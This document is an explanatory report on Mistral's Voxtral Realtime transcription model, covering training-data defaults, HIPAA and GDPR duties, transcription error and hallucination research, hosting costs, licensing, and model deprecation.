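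Mistral's help pages don't make clear whether the company trains on paying customers' data by default. In *Do you use my user data to train your Artificial Intelligence models?*, Mistral says that it may train on free users' data and that pay-as-you-go customers can opt out at any time, but it doesn't say whether those customers start opted in. In an earlier version of another page, *Can I opt out of my input or output data being used*, Mistral said that customers on the paid Scale plan were opted out by default. Paying customers would do best to switch training off in their account settings and keep a record that they did.

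Experimental models have weaker protection. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that since August, opting out for other products hasn't covered "Labs" or "Preview" models. Mistral also excludes these models from zero data retention. KIberblick found Voxtral 3 transcription models listed as public previews at their October launch, so it was unsafe to rely on settings made for older models when sending them confidential speech.

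Compensation for a leak could be very small. Mistral's September terms, quoted by ConductAtlas, cap each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A clinic that sent 1,000 hours of speech to Voxtral Realtime in a year, at $0.006 a minute, would pay $360. The August summary reports that Mistral stopped exempting breaches of confidentiality from the cap.

### What HIPAA requires

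HIPAA and the GDPR impose duties on organisations and do not certify models as compliant. A hospital can therefore break the law using the same downloaded model that another hospital uses lawfully.

HIPAA's privacy rule applies to health plans, clearinghouses that convert health data between formats, and certain providers of care. An outsider that handles patients' information on behalf of one of these organisations is a "business associate", and the two need a written contract. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) defines the term to include anyone who "creates, receives, maintains, or transmits" such information for the organisation, but excludes members of its own workforce, such as a typist on a hospital's staff. HHS's *Business Associates* lists an independent medical transcriptionist as an example of a business associate.

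Mistral's API resembles the independent transcriptionist, because Mistral receives the recording and returns text. If the hospital runs Voxtral Realtime on its own server, Mistral receives no patient information, so HIPAA requires no contract between them. HIPAA would require a contract with Mistral or another company if that company provided technical support that involved looking at transcripts.

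Running the model on a rented server involves another company. Mintz's *HHS Publishes Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* (2016) quotes HHS's position that a cloud company is a business associate if it processes or stores electronic health information for a hospital. This is true even if the company stores only encrypted data and has no key (ZwillGen, 2016). So a hospital using the "private cloud" mentioned in Mistral's announcement may not need a HIPAA contract with Mistral, but it does need one with the cloud company.

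The contract must state what the business associate may do with the information, forbid other uses and require safeguards. HHS doesn't allow a hospital to share patients' information for a business associate's own purposes, except for the associate's management and administration. Training a general speech model is hard to fit within that limit. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Healthcare AI Deployment Compliance Through Contracting BAAs and Data Governance* (2026), advises against using patients' information to train general-purpose models.

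Mistral AI's standard contract for personal data, the *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), doesn't mention HIPAA and allows Mistral to train on customers' data unless they have opted out. A US hospital would therefore need a separate agreement with Mistral before it sent patients' speech to the API. AssemblyAI (2025) advertises a standard agreement of this kind, and OpenAI requires one before customers use its API for patient data. Local processing makes it simpler to comply with HIPAA, but a hospital can also comply while using a cloud service.

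A patient's recording stays under HIPAA even with the name removed, because the law's list of identifying details includes voice prints. Morgan Lewis warns that state privacy laws may still apply where HIPAA doesn't, as with many consumer health apps.

### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, which includes most recordings of conversations and their transcripts. The organisation that decides why and how to use the information is the controller. A company that handles it on the controller's behalf is a processor, and Article 28 requires a contract between them. Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or medical care provided under professional secrecy.

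The controller also has to tell people how it uses their data, collect only what it needs, keep the data secure, and delete the data when it no longer needs them. A clinic that transcribes on its own computers has no outside processor to make a contract with, but it still has all its other duties.

Under Mistral's addendum, the API customer is the controller and Mistral is the processor. But Mistral becomes a controller, using the data for its own purposes, when it trains models on the data or monitors the API for abuse. Opting out ends the training, and zero data retention ends the abuse monitoring.

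A more basic problem for medical users is that the addendum lists "None" under "special categories" in its description of the data that Mistral will process. The GDPR uses that term for health data and several other sensitive kinds of information. ConductAtlas (2026) lists every sentence that Mistral changed in the July version, and this entry isn't among them. A clinic that sent consultations to the API would be sending health data under a contract that lists none, so it should first ask Mistral to correct the description.

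Customers also have limited means of checking what happens on Mistral's servers, whereas a hospital can inspect its own server at any time. The addendum allows an independent auditor to visit once a year, but only if documents haven't settled the matter. The customer must give 90 days' notice and pay for the visit.

France also requires any company that hosts health data for others to have a certificate known as HDS, according to G_NIUS's *Simplific'Action* (2026). The penalty for hosting such data without one is a €45,000 fine and three years in prison, according to the French digital health agency, Agence du Numérique en Santé (2026). A hospital that keeps everything on its own machines has no outside host to check, but one that rents servers or uses an API has to find out whether the rule applies and whether the host has the certificate.

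### Investment firms have to keep the recording

Privacy law generally favours deleting audio early, but investment firms often aren't allowed to. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, they must record telephone conversations about client orders and tell clients about the recording. They must keep the recordings for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks. The detailed rules also require that the recordings can be replayed but not altered.

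A live transcript can't replace those recordings, but it could help compliance staff search old calls or warn them of a problem during a call. The bank would still have to protect five years of clients' conversations, wherever the model runs.

Mistral suggests in its announcement that its models can be used for regulatory compliance, with speaker labels and timestamps that allow "precise audit trails". Voxtral Realtime provides neither, so this use needs V2. A bank that wants V2 on its own servers must arrange it with Mistral. The terms for such installations make the customer alone responsible for configuring the servers (Mistral AI, 2026). Under its general terms, Mistral also provides its products "as is", without a warranty that they are fit for a particular purpose. If a faulty installation loses part of a client's call, the bank will have to answer to the regulator.

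### Government

For governments, privacy also depends on which country controls the machines. VentureBeat reported that France's Ministry of the Armed Forces signed a framework agreement in January 2026 that gives the military access to Mistral's AI models. The agreement requires the models to run on infrastructure under French control.

Mistral's ordinary API wouldn't meet that condition, even though Mistral is a French company. The company makes no commitment about where its standard service processes data, according to Mistral AI's *Regional inference*. Customers can choose an EU service instead, but it uses several data centres across the EU and neighbouring countries in the European Free Trade Association. Account details and usage statistics may still leave the region. Downloadable weights suit a military customer much better, because the customer can run them on a network with no internet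 connection.

The agreement shows demand for this kind of control, but it doesn't show that French forces use Voxtral Realtime. The ministry signed it before the model's release, and VentureBeat doesn't mention transcription as part of it. France's public health agency, Santé publique France, has also tested a Mistral model, but for analysing data and writing summaries.

### Consent and stored transcripts

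Recording a conversation may still require consent when the transcription runs locally. California, for example, requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation, and in Germany recording someone's private words without permission can be a crime. KIberblick advises companies to get every participant's consent before transcribing a meeting. A program that discards the audio immediately may fall outside some recording laws, but the transcript is still personal data under the GDPR.

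Voxtral Realtime may transcribe people who don't know it is running. Stock told VentureBeat that note-taking apps can pick up another conversation in the background. In a shared hospital room, that could put one patient's words into another patient's notes. The model doesn't label speakers, so the transcript wouldn't show that a different person had spoken.

Transcripts also need protection. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OCR Issues New Guidance Applying Security Rule to Digital Voice Transmissions* (2022) lists HHS precautions for recordings and transcripts of remote consultations, including encryption, a login, and a device that locks automatically when idle. The firm also recommends keeping an up-to-date inventory of the devices and apps involved. If a hospital lets 300 doctors transcribe on their own laptops, transcripts could leak from any of 300 devices. One well-protected hospital server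 would be easier to manage, and the audio still wouldn't go to Mistral.

### When the transcript is wrong

A private transcript can still harm a patient if it contains the wrong dose. Voxtral Realtime has a word error rate (WER) of 4.9% on FLEURS in English. At that rate, the transcript of a ten-minute consultation at 150 words a minute would have about 74 errors, and a real conversation would probably have more. Most would probably be harmless, but WER counts "fifty milligrams" in place of "fifteen milligrams" as one error, the same as "a" in place of "the". Doctors also can't give Voxtral Realtime a list of drug names to expect.

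Invented text is a different danger because it can read perfectly well. The best-known evidence comes from *Careless Whisper* (2024), in which Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper on more than 13,000 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for instance because they added violence or false claims about people. One transcript mentioned "hyperactivated antibiotics", a drug that doesn't exist. Inventions were more common when speakers paused for longer, which people with aphasia often do.

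The study tested Whisper as it was in 2023, so its 1% isn't an estimate for Voxtral Realtime. Voxtral may do better during pauses because it was trained to output padding when nobody is speaking, but Mistral's researchers had to stop it from neglecting the audio during training. Stock said existing apps have a problem with inventing text from background noise, and that Mistral had worked hard on its data and training to prevent this. Neither he nor the announcement gave a rate of invented text for Voxtral Realtime, and an ordinary WER doesn't separate invented sentences from misheard words.

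A slow computer can cause the opposite error. If antirez's program can't keep up with live speech, it skips some of the audio, which might include the patient mentioning an allergy. A clinic that gains privacy by moving transcription from a fast remote server to an old laptop could therefore lose part of the conversation.

Many medical products have a language model turn the transcript into a clinical note, which can add errors even when the transcript is accurate. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to check 12,999 sentences from such notes. They found invented information in 1.47% of the sentences and an omission rate of 3.45%. They classed 44% of the inventions as serious enough to affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

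Deleting audio to protect privacy can make transcription errors harder to find. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians used a Whisper-based tool from Nabla, which deleted the audio for data safety reasons. A doctor who later doubted a sentence in the transcript had no recording to compare it with. A clinic that runs Voxtral Realtime on its own server could keep the encrypted audio until the doctor approves the note, then delete it.

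## What does it cost, and what does its licence allow?

Mistral charges $0.006 per minute of audio, or $0.36 per hour, for Voxtral Realtime through its API. The downloadable weights are free, and their Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use. Running them on a rented graphics card saves money only if the card handles several conversations at once for most of the rented hours.

### The API price

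At launch, Voxtral Realtime cost $0.006 per minute, twice as much as the batch model, V2, at $0.003. In its announcement, Mistral claimed the "lowest price point" for V2 and said that V2 cost one-fifth as much as ElevenLabs' Scribe v2. Those comparisons are between services for finished recordings. Mistral didn't compare Voxtral Realtime's price with that of any other live service, so its lowest-price claim doesn't apply to Voxtral Realtime.

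Some applications cost more than $0.36 per hour because they need two streams. The dual-delay display sends the same audio to both streams, while a call centre that transcribes the caller and operator separately needs one for each. If Mistral bills each stream in full, including silence, these applications each cost $0.72 per hour of conversation.

Processing in the EU seems to cost 10% more. KIberblick found that Mistral charges 1.1 times the list price on its EU service, but couldn't tell whether this applied to transcription, because the documentation gives only prices per token. Opper lists Voxtral Realtime at $0.0066 per minute on its EU route and $0.006 on its other route, which suggests that the surcharge does apply to transcription.

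One person transcribing two hours of meetings a day, 220 days a year, would pay $158 a year. A call centre with 50 operators, each on the phone for five hours a day, 250 days a year, would pay $22,500 a year, or $45,000 with two streams per call.

Transcription is a small part of the cost of running a voice agent. Mistral's complete agent service, launched with Voxtral 3, costs $0.04 per minute with the language model Mistral Small 4 and $0.08 with a larger one. Le Recul notes that live transcription bought separately costs a fifth of the lower price. It also found that ElevenLabs listed its own agent service at $0.08 per minute, and that Mistral's price list doesn't mention phone numbers or call charges.

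### Renting a graphics card instead

A rented card costs the same per hour whether anyone is talking or not. It breaks even with the API when

average number of live streams = hourly rent ÷ $0.36.

The average has to include every hour of rent, even those when nobody speaks. Suppose a card with 16 GB of memory, the minimum Mistral recommends, rents for $0.60 an hour. (This is a round number for illustration, since rents differ between cloud companies.) It then needs an average of 1.7 streams to match the API:

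| Streams running all the time | Rent per hour of audio | Compared with the API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.60 | 67% more |
| 2 | $0.30 | 17% less |
| 3 | $0.20 | 44% less |

The table stops at three because a card of this size may not have enough memory for many more long sessions.

Few organisations have people talking around the clock. Take an office that averages two streams during an eight-hour day, 22 days a month, which is 352 hours of audio:

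| Way of running the model | Cost per month |
|---|---|
| Mistral's API | $127 |
| Card rented only during working hours | $106 |
| Card rented day and night | $438 |

The office saves $21 a month if it remembers to switch the card off, and loses $311 if it doesn't.

That leaves out the staff time needed to install updates, restart sessions and respond when the server hangs in the middle of a meeting. KIberblick makes the same point about Whisper, which is free to run but needs hardware and someone to maintain it. If maintenance takes four hours a month at $75 an hour, it adds $300 a month. Even with the card switched off at night, the office would then need more than six simultaneous streams throughout the working day to break even, which is probably too many for a 16 GB card.

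The calculation looks better for a call centre. If a larger card rents for $2.50 an hour, again only during working hours, and staff costs are the same, the total is $740 a month. Self-hosting then breaks even with the API at about 12 simultaneous conversations. With 30, the API would cost about $1,900 a month, so self-hosting would save roughly $720 even after adding $440 for a backup card. Before relying on that saving, the call centre would have to test whether one card can handle 30 conversations at once.

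Someone who already owns a suitable computer pays only for electricity. If the computer draws 150 watts and a kilowatt-hour costs $0.20, each hour of audio costs three cents. Buying a $2,000 computer just for transcription makes less sense, because recovering the price would take about 6,000 hours of audio, or three years of eight-hour working days.

For most small users, then, price is a weak reason to run the model themselves. Privacy and independence from Mistral are better ones.

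### What Apache 2.0 permits and requires

Voxtral Realtime is released under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying royalties. A company can build it into a product it sells, or charge others for access to a copy on its own servers. It can also train the model further on its own recordings and keep the result private, since the licence doesn't require anyone to publish their changes.

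The main duties apply to people who pass the model on. They must:

- include a copy of the licence;
- mark the files they changed;
- keep the existing copyright and attribution notices, including any in a file called NOTICE.

A hospital that uses the model internally doesn't have to do any of this. Neither does a company that lets customers send audio to its server without giving them the weights.

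mlx-community's version for Apple computers is an example of redistribution. Its page names Mistral's original, describes the conversion to another number format and gives the licence as Apache 2.0.

The licence also gives users the right to any patents held by the model's contributors that their own contributions would otherwise infringe. A user who sues anyone, claiming that the model infringes a patent, loses this right. The licence doesn't cover trademarks, so a company can say that its product uses Voxtral Realtime but can't present the product as Mistral's.

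The licence disclaims all warranties, including any warranty that the model doesn't infringe other people's rights. This matters because Mistral hasn't disclosed what data it trained the model on. If a court found that Mistral had no right to use some of the recordings, the licence would give users no claim against the company.

### The extra sentence in the model card

Mistral also states in the model card that users must not use the model in a way that "infringes, misappropriates, or otherwise violates any third party's rights", a rule that Apache 2.0 does not contain.

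The sentence usually changes little, because infringing someone's rights is already unlawful. For example, a company that transcribes a film and sells the script may infringe the film's copyright whatever the transcription software's licence. But the sentence covers third-party rights in general, including intellectual property. Read literally, it would also forbid secretly transcribing a conversation if doing so violates a speaker's right to privacy.

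It isn't clear whether the sentence is a binding condition or just a reminder. A reminder is the more natural reading, because Mistral calls the licence simply "Apache 2.0" everywhere else. If the sentence is binding, someone who broke privacy law with the model might also lose permission to use it, which couldn't happen under Apache 2.0 alone. A company planning to build a product on the model should therefore still show the sentence to its lawyers.

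### Open weights or open source?

Mistral describes Voxtral Realtime as open-weights in its announcement, but in the model card it counts the model "among the first open-source solutions" with accuracy close to that of offline systems at a delay under half a second.

The stricter meaning of open source comes from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software and published one for AI systems in October 2024. The AI definition requires developers to release the weights and the code used to train and run the system, and to describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They don't have to release the data itself.

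Voxtral Realtime fails this test because Mistral published neither its training code nor a detailed description of the training data. Its weights are available under a suitable licence, and anyone can read the code that runs it in vLLM. Some critics find even this definition too lenient, because it doesn't require developers to release the data itself.

The distinction hardly matters to someone who only wants to transcribe speech. It matters more to a researcher who wants to know why the model does badly on Arabic, or to a public body that has to show what data a system was trained on. They can examine and retrain the weights, but they can't trace an error to the training recordings that caused it.

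Licences also vary within the Voxtral family. Mistral labels V2 "Premier", its term for commercial models. Voxtral TTS, the text-to-speech model, has a Creative Commons licence that allows only non-commercial use. A company can therefore download Voxtral Realtime to transcribe its customers' speech, but it needs a separate agreement to answer them with a downloaded copy of Voxtral TTS.

### Voxtral 3 costs more and has no public weights

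When Mistral launched Voxtral 3 on 20 October 2026, the price of live transcription rose by a third:

| Model | Price per minute | Price per hour | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | $0.003 | $0.18 | No |
| Voxtral Realtime | $0.006 | $0.36 | Yes |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | $0.0035 | $0.21 | No |
| Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | $0.004 | $0.24 | No |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime 3 | $0.008 | $0.48 | No |

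The extra $0.12 per hour buys turn detection, speaker labels and many more languages, so a developer who needs these may well find it cheap. The prices may not last, though, as all the new models launched as public previews and KIberblick advised customers to expect changes before general release. Mistral has already given two prices for Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3: $0.0035 in the launch announcement and $0.003 in its technical account of 1 December, which doesn't mention a price cut.

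Le Recul called Voxtral 3 the first generation of the family with no open model. Mistral's launch announcement does offer customers "self-deployment on your own infrastructure", but they have to arrange this with the sales team, and Mistral publishes no price for it. The title of Bartlett's article, which says that the new voice model stays on Mistral's servers, is therefore slightly overstated. By contrast, developers can download Voxtral Realtime without asking anyone.

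There was no sign of public weights by early December. KIberblick, Bartlett and Le Recul each found none in the eight days after the launch. In the summary of its December account, Mistral announces an open-source release of its text normalizer, which cleans up transcripts before scoring. The normalizer will help outsiders repeat Mistral's scoring, but it can't transcribe speech.

Mistral still releases weights for other models, including the much larger Mistral Large 4. ChangeRadar's *Mistral*, a page that tracks the company's models and prices, dates that model to 30 September 2026, three weeks before Voxtral 3. The Mini version of Voxtral 3 starts from Ministral 3B, which anyone can download. Mistral hasn't explained why it hasn't released the weights of the speech models it trained from these open language models, but it may see voice agents as a business to protect.

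Developers who want a recent model with a permissive licence have other options. Bartlett recommends Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which covers 30 languages, and IBM's Granite Speech 5.0 TurboCTC, which covers seven and takes up less than 1 GB. Both are under Apache 2.0. IBM also offers a version of Granite under a licence that forbids commercial use, so it matters which version a developer downloads.

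### When Mistral withdraws a model

Companies that sell access to models usually retire them in two stages. They first declare a model deprecated, which means it still works but customers should move to another. Later they switch it off.

V2 has reached the first stage. Mistral's *Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2* (2026) gives the model's deprecation date as 31 October 2026, when it was less than nine months old, and names Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 as the replacement. V2 had replaced the 2025 Voxtral Mini, which Mistral switched off on 31 May, so a customer who followed Mistral's advice had to change models twice in one year.

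The notice doesn't cover Voxtral Realtime, and it is unclear whether Mistral has set an end date for the hosted version. Mistral's *Models Overview* still featured it as a current model in June, before it had a successor. ChangeRadar also lists it as active, but its table dates from 15 June and still lists V2 as active. API customers should check Mistral's own list before they build anything new on the February model.

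If Mistral withdrew Voxtral Realtime from the API, customers might not get much warning. According to ChangeRadar's dates, most of the models Mistral deprecated in the first half of 2026 had 10 to 15 weeks left before withdrawal, and experimental ones had four to six. Some that it deprecated in late 2025 had less than a month. Customers who moved to Voxtral Realtime's successor at the October price would pay a third more and have to test their application again.

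None of this affects downloaded copies. Users have the weights on their own disks and can run them without asking Mistral's permission or connecting to its servers. The copyright licence in Apache 2.0 is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", so Mistral can release later versions on other terms but can't withdraw the rights it has already granted. If Mistral took the February weights off Hugging Face, people with copies could still legally share them.

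Mistral stopped offering its first language model, Mistral 7B, through its API in March 2025, but ChangeRadar still found it among Mistral's listed models, under Apache 2.0, on 25 November 2026.

Other companies can also keep hosting an open model after its developer stops. In August 2026, nearly three months after the 2025 Voxtral Mini disappeared from Mistral's API, OpenRouter's *Voxtral Mini 3B 2507* listed one provider still offering it. The provider charged $0.000017 per second of audio, or about six cents an hour. Its uptime over the previous three days was 98.06%, which means almost half an hour of downtime a day, so a cheap host may not suit a call centre. Voxtral Realtime has outside hosts too. Wiro's *Voxtral-Mini-4B-Realtime-2602* (2026) listed it as active in November.

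A downloaded model doesn't improve, and the software that runs it keeps changing. Newer versions of that software may not run the model without patches, so anyone who wants to use it for years should store a working version with the weights.
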